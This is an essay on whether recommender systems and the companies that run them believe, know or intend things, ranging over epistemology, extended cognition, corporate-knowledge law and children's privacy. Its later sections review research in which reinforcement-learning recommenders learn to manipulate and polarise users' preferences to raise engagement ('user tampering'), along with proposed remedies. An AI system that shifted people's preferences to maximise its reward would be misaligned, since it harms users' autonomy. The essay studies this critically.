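The strength of the belief also matters. If system B records "expecting a baby: 0.11" for a customer, and we call this a belief, we should say the store thinks she probably isn't pregnant. The sample profile in system C is also hedged, and believing that someone may be pregnant is different from believing that she is.

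### From belief to knowledge

Even a system that firmly and correctly believed the customer was pregnant might not know it. Since Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, most philosophers have accepted that a true belief can be well supported and still fall short of knowledge. Suppose the customer buys lotion and zinc for her pregnant sister, and system C concludes that the customer herself is pregnant. By coincidence she is, although she has bought nothing for herself yet. The conclusion is reasonable and true, but the evidence for it came from her sister's pregnancy.

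A good statistical prediction can involve a less obvious kind of luck. Suppose a well-tested score gives 100 customers a 0.9 probability of being pregnant, and 90 of them are. When the store is right about one of these women, its evidence about her is no better than its evidence about the ten it is wrong about. The store can know that about nine in ten customers with this score are pregnant, which is a fact about the group.

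A higher probability doesn't obviously solve the problem. Someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of a million has a 0.999999 probability of losing, yet many philosophers deny that she knows before the draw that she will lose. They have to explain why a less reliable pregnancy test can let a woman know whether she is pregnant.

Robert Nozick's answer was that a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. If the woman were not pregnant, the test would almost certainly have been negative and she would not believe she was pregnant. If the ticket had won, its owner would still have expected to lose until she heard the result. The store's score resembles the ticket owner's expectation, because a customer who bought the same things for her sister would have had the same score.

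Nozick's condition may be too strict. Ernest Sosa pointed out that someone who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute knows a moment later that it is in the basement, even though she would believe the same if it had snagged on the way. Many philosophers therefore prefer to ask whether the belief could easily have been false. A belief based on a score of 0.9 could easily be false, since the store is wrong about one in ten customers with that score. A due date the customer entered in the baby registry herself would be much better evidence, because few people who aren't pregnant would enter one.

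## Who does the knowing: the model, the company or both

If a customer enters her due date in a store's baby registry, the evidence is good enough for someone to know that she is pregnant, but it is less clear who knows it. The software stores the date, perhaps no employee has read it, and the company is neither a program nor a person in the ordinary sense. Some philosophers and lawyers think software with no beliefs of its own can still be part of how a company knows things.

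### Software as part of the operator's mindreading

The philosopher Uwe Peters argues for a version of this idea in *Reclaiming Control*. He grants that the software can't read minds and focuses instead on the people who run it, whom he calls website operators.

He distinguishes simple tracking from psychometric tracking. Simple tracking, which he says Amazon and Netflix use, produces "you might also like" suggestions without ever recording that the customer prefers anything. Psychometric tracking explicitly assigns psychological features to users, such as a score for extraversion.

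Some researchers hold that even a trait like extraversion only summarises behaviour, so assigning it to someone isn't mindreading. Peters follows the philosopher Shannon Spaulding in arguing that a trait can also carry an assumption about someone's feelings. If we call an elderly woman nurturing, we expect her to buy presents for her grandchildren. She could do that resentfully, but we expect it because we assume that she cares about them.

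Simple tracking assigns no traits, so Peters turns to what operators take for granted. He finds it odd for the store's owner to say, "The software recommends a pram to this customer, but that doesn't mean she is likely to want one," because it is hard to see why the owner would then use the software. He concludes that operators implicitly ascribe interests and desires to users, meaning that their decisions presuppose these states even if nobody consciously thinks about them. Operators also check the software's results, retrain it and feed it new kinds of data, so Peters counts them as part of the tracking. If they are part of it and ascribe mental states, the tracking involves mindreading.

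The odd sentence isn't enough to establish the ascription. A baker would sound odd if he denied that his customers have stomachs, but he can put out the bread without having any view about stomachs. Similarly, the store's owner can decline to say why people click. Perhaps they want a pram, or perhaps they like the photograph, as Bob liked the cover photos on the articles about student politics. Peters's sense of "implicit" may be wide enough to include this owner, but very little is then needed to count as mindreading. At most, the argument supports ascribing an interest in prams. Pregnancy isn't a mental state, and the argument doesn't show that anyone must ascribe it to the customer.

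### Otto's notebook

So far the software could be just a tool that operators use, like a telephone. Peters uses the theory of extended cognition to argue that the operators' mindreading happens partly in the software. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that things outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to remember in a notebook. He and Inga, whose memory is healthy, both hear about an exhibition and go to the museum. Inga remembers where it is, while Otto looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook entry is part of Otto's belief about where the museum is, because it does for him what memory does for Inga.

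Peters takes five conditions from this literature and argues that recommenders often meet them.

| Condition | Otto and his notebook | Operators and their software |
|---|---|---|
| It does something we would call thinking if it happened in the head | The entry guides Otto as Inga's memory guides her | A bookseller who grouped similar customers in her head would be working out what they want |
| It is reliably available and typically used | Otto routinely carries and consults it | Operators use it whenever they personalise a page |
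| The person automatically accepts what it provides | Otto trusts the address | Operators let the recommendations appear without checking each one |
| The person can easily get at the information | Otto opens the notebook | Operators can see the results online |
| The two continuously affect each other | Otto writes entries and later acts on them | Operators measure results, adjust the software and measure again |

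Other philosophers added the last condition in response to Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who object that the theory confuses what causes thinking with what thinking consists of. A student who can't concentrate without coffee depends on the coffee, but it isn't part of her reasoning. Likewise, Otto may depend on his notebook, and operators on their software, while all the thinking happens in their heads.

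Orestis Palermos, on whom Peters draws, answers with the example of an astronomer at a telescope. She sees a blurred shape and adjusts the lens until she can make out a comet. Each adjustment depends partly on what she sees, which is partly the result of her earlier adjustments. Palermos argues that neither the astronomer nor the telescope could find the comet alone, and that we can't separate the inputs of one from the outputs of the other. He concludes that we should attribute the observation to one system that contains both. Peters says the same about operators and software, since the operators' adjustments shape the results that prompt their next adjustments.

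This reply would count too many things as part of a thinker's reasoning. To find the right dose of a drug, a doctor measures a patient's blood pressure, changes the dose and measures again. The doctor and the patient's arteries affect each other throughout, and she couldn't find the dose without them, but few people would say that the arteries do part of her reasoning. The loop shows that we can't explain the result by studying the doctor alone, and we need a further argument to show that the whole loop thinks. Peters can answer that arteries fail his other conditions, which is why he uses all five as guides, but then the feedback loop doesn't by itself make a cause part of the reasoning.

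### When no employee opens the record

Otto reads his notebook himself, whereas the staff at a large store may well never open the pregnant customer's record. The software updates the record, reads it and chooses which prams to recommend without their involvement.

Peters anticipates part of this problem, arguing that if the operators were later asked to justify a recommendation, they would mention the user's interests. But what they would say if asked isn't necessarily something they already think. They also usually look at results for large groups of customers rather than individuals, and adjust the software for everyone. So they may well believe that people who see prams tend to want them, but none of them has a belief about this customer that her record could extend.

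A defender of Peters could point out that, for Clark and Chalmers, Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. The store might similarly believe what is in its records before anyone reads them. But Otto wrote the address down because he accepted it. Clark and Chalmers considered, but were unsure about, requiring that the person consciously endorsed the information at some point. The customer's record would fail this requirement because no one at the store ever endorsed anything in it.

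Peters argues only that, if we accept common conditions for extended cognition, operators' mindreading sometimes extends into their software. He doesn't defend extended cognition, beyond citing a review which found it "by no means clear" that the arguments for it can't work. A reader who rejects the theory can accept that operators ascribe interests to users and still think of the software as a tool. Even a reader who accepts the theory needs a further argument to get from extended belief to extended knowledge, because knowledge requires justification. Carter, Clark and Palermos, in *New humans?*, ask what justification minimally requires of a person who thinks partly with technology, and suggest that existing and future devices can provide it.

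### Whether good consequences are a reason to accept the theory

Peters also recommends the theory for its ethical benefits, and here he applies it to users as well. Someone who opens Netflix without knowing what she wants can find out by clicking on a few suggestions and responding to the next ones, much as a diner does by imagining the dishes on a menu. If the software is part of her mind while she does this, a company that alters it for profit without her consent might be committing something like personal assault. The company's access to it might also intrude on her private thoughts. And if the software is part of the company's mind, the company is more directly responsible for the harm the software does.

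These are reasons to want the theory to be true, or to write laws as if it were, but they aren't evidence that it is. The benefits also conflict. If the same ranking software is part of both the user's mind and the company's, a regulator who orders changes to protect the user is altering part of the company's mind without the company's consent. Engineers who fix an ordinary bug would be altering part of millions of users' minds. Peters accepts that companies own and manage the software, and suggests that ownership and control should shift towards users who are closely involved with it, but a legislature could decide that without relying on any theory about minds.

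His argument works better for legal concepts than for belief. Lawmakers define assault in order to protect people, so they can fairly consider whom a wider definition would protect. But whether an operator believes something about a customer doesn't seem to depend on how useful it would be to say so.

### The company as a believer

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be an agent if its procedures give it representations of the world, goals and the ability to act on both. Their argument doesn't require anyone's mind to extend into a machine, and it allows an organisation's attitudes to differ from those of its members.

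Suppose three managers at the store have to decide whether to treat a customer as pregnant. They agree that the store should do so if and only if she bought the lotion and zinc for herself and these purchases are a reliable sign of pregnancy.

| | Did she buy them for herself? | Are they a reliable sign? | Should the store treat her as pregnant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
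| Manager 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Manager 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority answers contradict the rule they all accept. The managers could avoid this by voting only on the two reasons and deriving the conclusion from them. The store would then treat the customer as pregnant even though two of the three managers think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that we can't work out a group's view on a question just by counting its members' views on that question.

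A company can also adopt a general policy, such as sending maternity offers to every customer whose pregnancy score is above 0.8. It then acts on the score of a woman no manager has heard of. This handles the unopened record better than Peters's account does, because the policy belongs to the company and nobody has to look at her entry. It also explains why the system's design matters. Target's marketers used a pregnancy score, so their policy was about pregnancy. Managers who run system A, which has only learned numbers, adopt a policy of showing people what they are likely to click on or buy, so the company has at most a view about the woman's future clicks and purchases.

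However, a company can act on a score without believing that the customer is pregnant. Coupons are cheap, so a store might sensibly send one to everybody with a pregnancy score above 0.3, even though most of them may not be pregnant. To believe that a particular customer is pregnant, the company would need to rely on that claim more widely, for instance by planning its stock around her due date or correcting records that conflict with it.

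### Charging a company with what its software holds

Courts had to decide what companies know long before recommender systems existed. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, even if they never tell their managers. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court allowed a jury to combine what several employees knew, so the bank could count as knowing something that no single employee did.

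Samir Chopra and Laurence White extend this approach to software in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They propose treating some programs as legal agents of the companies that use them, so that the law can attribute a program's information to the company as it does a clerk's. Roughly, they would say that a program knows a piece of information if the information is true, a reliable process produced it, and the program can readily access it and use it in its work. A due date in the baby registry could meet these conditions, unlike a label such as "expecting a baby: 0.11".

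The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis draws on the Otto example. According to *Reclaiming Control*, he proposes that a corporation knows the information in its algorithms when an employee or an algorithm, acting for the corporation, typically consults it, accepts it more or less automatically, can easily reach it and uses it to the corporation's benefit. Because an algorithm can do the consulting, a corporation can know what is in a record that no employee has opened. For liability, Diamantis considers whether the corporation has a high degree of control over the algorithm and a substantial claim to what it produces.

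Peters thinks his own conditions protect this proposal from the objections to extended cognition, but Diamantis may not need that protection. When a court charges an employer with what a clerk knew, it is deciding that the employer should bear the consequences, whether or not the information reached the employer's mind. It can make the same decision when software holds the information.

### "Actual knowledge" that a user is under 13

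American law on children's privacy depends partly on what a company knows about its users. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It covers services directed to children, and any other operator with "actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child". The Federal Trade Commission's rule under COPPA has "collecting or maintaining" instead of "collecting". A general social network can therefore have no duties under COPPA toward a twelve-year-old user until it knows that she is under 13.

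Suppose a model estimates from a user's clicks that she is probably twelve. The FTC's COPPA policy statement from early 2026 comes close to treating this as knowledge. Under the statement, an operator has actual knowledge that a user is a child if an age-verification mechanism identifies the user as 11. A footnote defines age verification broadly enough to include tools that infer a likely age from various signals. But the FTC doesn't specify how high a model's confidence score must be before it has "identified" anyone. A score of 0.99 for being under 13 probably qualifies, but 0.55 might not.

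No court has settled the question either, although one came close in a case that 29 states brought against Meta. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (29 June 2026) notes that the act doesn't define actual knowledge. Under the Supreme Court decisions it cites, showing that a company should have known a fact isn't enough, but a court may infer actual knowledge from circumstantial evidence. Deliberately avoiding learning a fact, known as wilful blindness, also counts.

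Meta argued that it had only suspicions. When users changed their date of birth to make themselves under 13, Meta disabled their accounts unless they proved they were older. One Meta employee called this "explicit knowledge". Another reported that about 70 per cent of these accounts seemed to belong to fraudsters who wanted Meta to delete the evidence. If so, up to 30 per cent could belong to children, and Meta could know that the group included children without knowing which accounts were theirs.

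At times, Meta told human reviewers to disable an account if between a quarter and a half of its photos showed a particular child and fewer than three showed a given teenager or adult. The states thought it common sense that Meta then knew the user was a child. Meta replied that judging age from photos is subjective and that it told reviewers to disable accounts when unsure. So even when an employee looks at a record and acts on it, the company may have only a suspicion.

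The evidence about software concerned "soft-matching", in which Meta predicts that two accounts belong to the same person. If Meta had already disabled one account because it judged the user to be a child, a match suggested that the other account was a child's too. In some contexts Meta disabled accounts that it had matched with more than 99 per cent confidence. It argued that the method was this accurate only in limited situations and gave probabilities rather than certainty. According to an internal document, using the matches for advertising but not for age checks was difficult to defend.

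That objection is stronger than it may look. A company can find a prediction good enough to sell advertisements without knowing that it is true, since a wrong guess costs little money. But the company has shown that it can get the information and use it, which meets two of Chopra and White's conditions. The accuracy of the matches is relevant to the others.

The wilful blindness argument doesn't require the software to know anything. In *Global-Tech* (2011), which the court cited, the Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. People at Meta could have believed this about unused matches in general. An internal memo from 2020 recommended acting on accounts linked to those of known under-13s, and warned that the company's approach to the law "incentivizes not knowing". Meta offered innocent explanations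 for the links, such as parents connecting their accounts to a child's to supervise it.

The court found real factual disputes over all these categories and left them for trial. But it rejected Meta's claim that the act can't apply when a company learns a child's age only after collecting the data. A company usually has to collect some data to learn a user's age, so with that exception the rule would have applied in few cases.

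The trial ended without an answer. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) reports that the judge approved a settlement on 26 August, before the fifth day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and is expected to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years. It must also develop and test a model that identifies users under 13, and remove the accounts the model identifies. That obligation does not depend on whether the model's output counts as knowledge.

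The actual-knowledge standard gives companies a reason not to estimate ages, because an estimate may create duties they would not otherwise have. In IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* (2026), an executive at Yoti, which sells age checks, calls this a paradox and hopes that new rules will end it. In its policy statement, the FTC reduces the risk by promising not to take action against companies that collect data to check ages without first asking parents. Among other conditions, the companies must use the data only to check ages, delete it promptly and choose methods likely to be reasonably accurate. Reasonable accuracy is a better test than knowledge here. If a model flags 1,000 accounts and 900 belong to children, a company could protect those 900 without claiming to know the age of any one user.

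### Privacy without a human reader

Companies have another reason to care whether anyone knows what is in a record. If nobody does, perhaps nobody has invaded the user's privacy. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended this view in a 2005 article for the *Washington Post* about government surveillance. He argued that a computer can't invade privacy by collecting and sorting data, because it isn't sentient. He also argued that the sorting protects privacy by keeping most of the data away from human officers.

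Posner is right that a human reader can do a kind of harm that a database can't. An employee who learns of the customer's pregnancy may pity her, gossip about her or recognise her in the street. If the customer had to choose, she might reasonably prefer that a program read her purchases.

But machines also keep the data they collect. The security researcher Bruce Schneier contrasts computers with dogs. People don't mind undressing in front of a dog, which won't remember the details or tell anyone, but a computer can store them for years and pass them on. Even if no one reads a customer's record today, a hacker, a court or a new owner of the store may obtain it later. In Posner's own example, the computers sorted the data to find the part that officers would read.

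A program can also act on a record without showing it to anyone. The legal scholar Ryan Calo distinguishes the discomfort of feeling watched from the harm people suffer when information about them is used against them. If the store's software raised a customer's prices because it predicted that she was pregnant and in a hurry, she would suffer the second harm. Posner's point about sentience doesn't address this harm, because she would pay the higher price whether or not any employee knew the reason for it.

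If the law attributes a program's information to its owner, as in Chopra and White's theory, a company can't defend itself by saying that only its machines read a message. Peters's reply to that defense, that the company is intruding on part of the user's own mind, depends on the more doubtful claim that the user's mind extends into the company's software.

COPPA already treats privacy as something a company can violate without anyone reading the data. A service directed to children breaks the law if it collects a child's personal information without first getting parental consent, even if no employee ever opens the child's record.

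## Whether a recommender intends to influence its users

Suppose the pregnant customer opens a video app to watch one clip about prams and is still there an hour later. "It wants me to keep scrolling," she tells a friend. She may mean that the company wants this, in which case she is describing an ordinary human intention. Its managers may have set a target for the time people spend in the app, because more time means more advertising.

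She may instead mean the training objective, the quantity engineers set the training program to increase, such as watch time. This can differ from what the company wants. Managers at the online store may want loyal customers, while the engineers train the software to increase clicks.

Or she may mean that the trained model has a goal of its own and picks videos because they will keep her watching. Her sentence is literally true of the software only if the model has such a goal, and a model can do well on its training objective without one. If it has learned only to predict which clips people with similar histories finish, it picks each clip on that basis, and the hour she loses is a side effect of many accurate predictions.

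### Next clicks and long-run engagement

The recommenders described so far mostly estimate how a user will react to the item in front of her. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the reward, which in a recommender usually counts clicks, likes or other engagement. What it learns is a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation. Here the situation is the user's recent history and the action is an item to recommend. Training looks for the policy that brings the most reward over a whole series of recommendations:

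total = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Each r is the reward from one recommendation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose an app can show a user either a cat video or the first episode of a drama. She has a 0.5 chance of clicking on the cat video today, and a 0.5 chance of clicking on tomorrow's recommendation. Her chance of clicking on the episode is only 0.4, but some people who start the drama come back for more, so tomorrow's chance rises to 0.7 on average. With γ = 0.9 the totals are

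cat video: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95

first episode: 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.03

A ranker trained to predict the next click behaves as if γ were 0, so it picks the cat video. The episode scores higher in the longer sum because it changes what she will want to watch tomorrow. She may be glad of that change, but a post that made her angry would also score higher in that sum if anger brought her back.

Large platforms use the method. Kasirzadeh and Evans mention Facebook, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that work led by YouTube, Meta and others has produced significant gains on real services.

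Next-click rankers can change people too. If a ranker shows a new parent mostly baby videos because she clicks on them, she may lose touch with her other interests, but training doesn't reward the ranker for that change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, has terms for the cases in between. An incentive is present if some behaviour, such as driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, would improve performance. It is hidden from a program that optimises only for the next step, and revealed if an outer program compares several versions of the recommender over a longer period. Even then the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it can't learn which items drive people away.

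The same would presumably apply if managers tried several next-click rankers and kept the one with the most engagement after a month. Each ranker would predict only the next click, but the managers' choice between them would favour whichever changed its users in profitable ways.

### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, look for such incentives with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what. It contains a decision, a reward and any other relevant facts, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. In one of their examples an algorithm chooses posts for a user and its reward is her clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because she clicks on what interests her. There is also an indirect path:

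posts shown → changed opinions → clicks

Under their rule, a diagram allows an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. They call this an instrumental control incentive. The user's changed opinions lie on such a path, but her original opinions don't, because no post can alter what she thought before she saw it.

Some invented numbers show what the definition measures. Suppose the user clicks on an apolitical post with a probability of 0.5, and that such posts leave her opinions as they were. A political post stirs her up, and once stirred up she clicks on it with a probability of 0.6. If she could somehow see the political post and keep her calmer opinions, the probability would be 0.4. The post therefore gains 0.2 by changing her opinions. In general, let X be her opinions under the posts the system chooses and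 X_d her opinions if it had chosen some other posts, d. An incentive exists if, under every best policy,

average clicks with opinions X_d ≠ average clicks with opinions X

for some d, while the posts she sees stay the same.

The definition excludes side effects. Suppose the pregnant customer's father sees prams on her screen and works out her secret. If his discovery doesn't affect what she clicks on, no path leads from it to the reward, so the store's software has no incentive to bring it about, even if every successful policy does.

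Everitt's team acknowledge that the diagram has limits. It doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws it has to know what affects what. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the effects that the arrows represent might cancel out. Even a strong incentive is not an intention. It is a feature of the task that a perfect system would exploit, but a particular recommender may never have learned to exploit it.

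### Scoring against the original opinions

As a remedy, the team proposes rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. In the example, the political post now scores 0.4 rather than 0.6, so the apolitical post scores higher, at 0.5. The system can no longer raise its score by changing the user's opinions, although it still gains by showing her things she already likes.

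This works only if the click model leaves out the effects of earlier posts. If engineers fit it to records of people whom political posts had already stirred up, it will predict 0.6, and the incentive will return. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, a forerunner of the 2021 paper, suggest learning the model from an experiment that shows each user a single post. They also warn about proxies. A system with no incentive to change opinions might still have an incentive to change moods, and might choose the same inflammatory posts for that reason.

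Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a more practical difficulty, which is that people's interests also change for reasons unrelated to recommendations. If the store scored its recommendations against what the customer wanted in January, it would still fail to recommend prams after she became pregnant in March. The engineers could update the model of her interests from her recent clicks, but those clicks also reflect what the store has been showing her. To separate the store's influence from other causes, they would need to know how her interests would have changed without the recommendations.

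### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that blocks a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main illustration is a mouse on ice with a square to its left and another to its right. It ends up in the square it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips into the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. By choosing right, the mouse gets the cheese with a probability of

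0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and by choosing left it gets it with a probability of 0.30. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has the chance to learn this, it will start choosing left. The change shows that it was going right because of the cheese.

A thermostat gives a less obvious result. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes.

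Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose engineers train a recommender, freeze its policy and release it, and political posts then begin to bore people instead of stirring them up. The frozen policy keeps recommending political posts, but a version retrained on the new reactions recommends fewer. So the training process is an agent on this definition, but the frozen policy generally isn't. A feed that engineers retrain every night is an agent if we count the retraining as part of the feed.

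The test also casts doubt on the supposedly safe recommender, the one that predicts clicks from original opinions. Engineers commonly build such a click model from past records. If people had reacted to posts differently, the records would have been different, and so would the predicted clicks and the policy that training produced:

how people react to posts → predicted clicks → policy

Kenton's team conclude that this system may be influencing people in a goal-directed way after all. Whether it is depends on where the click model came from, which the original diagram doesn't show, so the same diagram could describe a system that has the problem and one that doesn't. They advise relying on such diagrams only if the rules for how users react and how rewards arise don't depend on anything else in the model. Tom Everitt is an author of both papers, so he is partly correcting his own work.

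A recommender that would adapt to changes in how posts affect opinions isn't necessarily trying to change those opinions. A doctor who wants to spare her patients a drug's side effects will also change her prescriptions when she learns something new about how the drug affects people. Likewise, a recommender designed to leave opinions alone would need to adapt to how posts affect them. The test is therefore better at ruling out an aim than at establishing one, because a system that wouldn't adapt isn't trying to influence its users, while one that would adapt may be trying either to cause a change or to prevent it.

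The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the model includes changed opinions but not clicks, the method labels changed opinions as the system's final goal. Adding clicks makes them the goal and changed opinions only a means to it. It also matters how the analyst divides up the software. Some systems have an actor that chooses items and a critic that estimates the reward from each choice. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent will conclude that it aims at accurate estimates and has no incentive to influence anyone. Treating the two parts as one system that chooses items for reward leads to the conclusion that the system does have an incentive to influence users.

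### User tampering

Carey and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that reinforcement learning in social media "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". Kasirzadeh and Evans turned this worry into two definitions. User tampering is learnable for a recommender if the recommender can change a user's preferences and would earn more reward by doing so. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

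Taken literally, the definition of exploitation is too broad, as the doctor example suggests. A recommender that avoided political posts so as not to change anyone would meet the definition, because it would behave differently if posts changed nobody. The definition fits better when the reward is simply engagement, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

They simulated a recommender that recommends 30 posts to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a separate probability of clicking on each kind of post. A "strong left" user starts with a probability of 0.4 for left-wing posts and 0.1 for each of the others, and the population also contains moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right users. The recommender isn't given these probabilities, only how many posts of each kind it has shown and how many the user has clicked on. They also built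 in a rule, loosely based on studies of social media, that posts from the opposing side make a user more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75.

The recommender learned by Q-learning, which keeps a number for every combination of a situation and an action. The number estimates all the reward to come if the system takes that action and then chooses as well as it can. After each recommendation the program moves the number towards

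reward now + γ × highest number in the next situation

If clicks become easier to get late in the series, the numbers go up first for the situations just before that point, then for the situations before those, and so on back to the beginning.

A simplified version shows what there was to learn. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies a strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.2. After four of them, 0.4 has risen to the maximum of 0.75. The expected clicks are

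30 left-wing posts: 30 × 0.4 = 12

4 right-wing posts, then 26 left-wing: 4 × 0.1 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9

A next-click ranker that had these probabilities would compare 0.4 with 0.1 at the start and never show a right-wing post.

The trained recommender followed something close to the second plan. In 10,000 test runs with each user, it used roughly the first quarter of the series to identify which side a left-wing user was on. In the second quarter it showed her mostly right-wing posts, despite their low click rate, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not gain by polarising the centrist, and mostly showed that user centrist posts. The same three phases appeared with simulated users it had not encountered in training, and repeating the training produced much the same policy.

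Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the series and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Its reward was similar, which they take as evidence that other policies can do nearly as well without exploiting tampering. But random recommendations polarise people too. In the simplified version, three right-wing posts among the first ten would raise the strong left user's chance from 0.4 to 0.69. Some of the alternative's reward may have come from accidental polarisation, so the comparison doesn't show how much reward a recommender would get if it didn't change users' preferences.

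The simulation used basic Q-learning because, with enough training, it provably finds the best policy. Platforms mostly use versions with neural networks, which have no such guarantee and might learn a harmless policy instead. The researchers also say that longer series, more varied sources and users whose interests change on their own still need testing.

### Penalising changes in preference

Carroll's team assume that any recommender will influence its users, and ask how a company could estimate a new recommender's influence before releasing it. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders offered and what people chose. To predict a user's next choice, the model first has to estimate the user's current preferences. It can then simulate how those preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

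Deciding which changes are bad is harder. The researchers settle for measuring how far a user's preferences move from her original preferences and from her "natural" ones, meaning those she would have developed with random recommendations. They then train a recommender on the sum of three scores, which rate each chosen item by her current, original and natural preferences.

Suppose a user originally preferred gardening to politics, with preferences of (1, 0), and would have kept those preferences with random recommendations. The feed has moved her to (0, 1). A purely political item, (0, 1), scores 1 by her current preferences, 0 by her original ones and 0 by those she would have had with random recommendations, for a sum of 1. A mixed item, (0.7, 0.7), scores 0.7 by all three, for a sum of 2.1. An ordinary recommender would pick the political item, and a penalised one would pick the mixed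 item.

The team tested this on simulated users whose preferences could drift towards either of two points. Users near one of these points chose much less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there. Averages over 1,000 simulated users were as follows.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By original preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
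| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had almost no value by their original preferences. The next-step recommender, which looks only one step ahead, moved users in the same direction, but less far.

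The penalised version's high sum is unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to increase that sum. Its engagement was 5.28, about 30 per cent below 7.49, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. Few companies would voluntarily accept such a loss, given that Google considered a gain of 0.04 per cent in watch time worth reporting in its test of written profiles.

These results relied on the true preferences of the simulated users, which no company would have. When the team instead trained the recommenders on reactions predicted by their model, the penalised version still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. The model overestimated the results of ordinary reinforcement learning, putting one version's sum at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, but it still scored both penalised versions above both unpenalised ones.

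Both experiments used simulated users, and the researchers decided how recommendations would change them. Carroll's team say that they chose a set-up in which a recommender trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiments show that training can find and exploit ways to influence users where these exist, but they can't show how much any real feed changes its users. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence occurs in practice.

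A platform could investigate this by randomly assigning some users to a feed trained on next clicks and others to one trained on long-run engagement. If the two groups' opinions diverged, the feeds would have had different effects, but the divergence might still be a side effect. To find out, researchers could retrain the long-run feed with a reward that gave no credit for changed opinions, and see whether it stopped recommending the posts that had changed them.

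### Formal definitions and human intentions

Computer scientists have tried to define intention in a way that applies to software. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects intention with instrumental goals, and belongs to a line of formal work that includes definitions by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, under definitions of this kind, a system intended an effect of its action if some other action would have been at least as good had the effect been guaranteed to happen anyway.

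In the simplified version of the political feed, suppose the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts would rise to 0.75 whatever the feed did. The best policy would then be to show her only left-wing posts, for 30 × 0.75 = 22.5 expected clicks. The four right-wing posts would no longer serve a purpose, so the feed intended the change they caused in her. Now suppose the right-wing posts also make her quarrel with her brother. If the quarrel would happen anyway, showing those posts would still increase expected clicks, so the feed didn't intend the quarrel.

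Philosophers and psychologists usually require more of an intention. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, collects several of their requirements. Michael Bratman holds that intentions store the results of deliberation and commit a person to them, so that other plans can take them into account. Someone who intends to walk to the bakery won't plan to buy more than she can carry. The political feed's software stores no such plan, although its three phases look like one. At each step it looks up the counts of posts and clicks and takes the action with the highest number. Nothing commits it to showing left-wing posts later, and no other decision takes such a commitment into account.

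Experiments by Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people also expect an intentional act to involve skill and awareness. A beginner who hits the bullseye once has been lucky, even if she was aiming for it. The feed has the skill, since it used the same strategy successfully over thousands of runs. Awareness here means knowing that one is carrying out the intention. Bridewell suggests that software might only need to be able to report which intentions it is carrying out, but the feed can't report anything.

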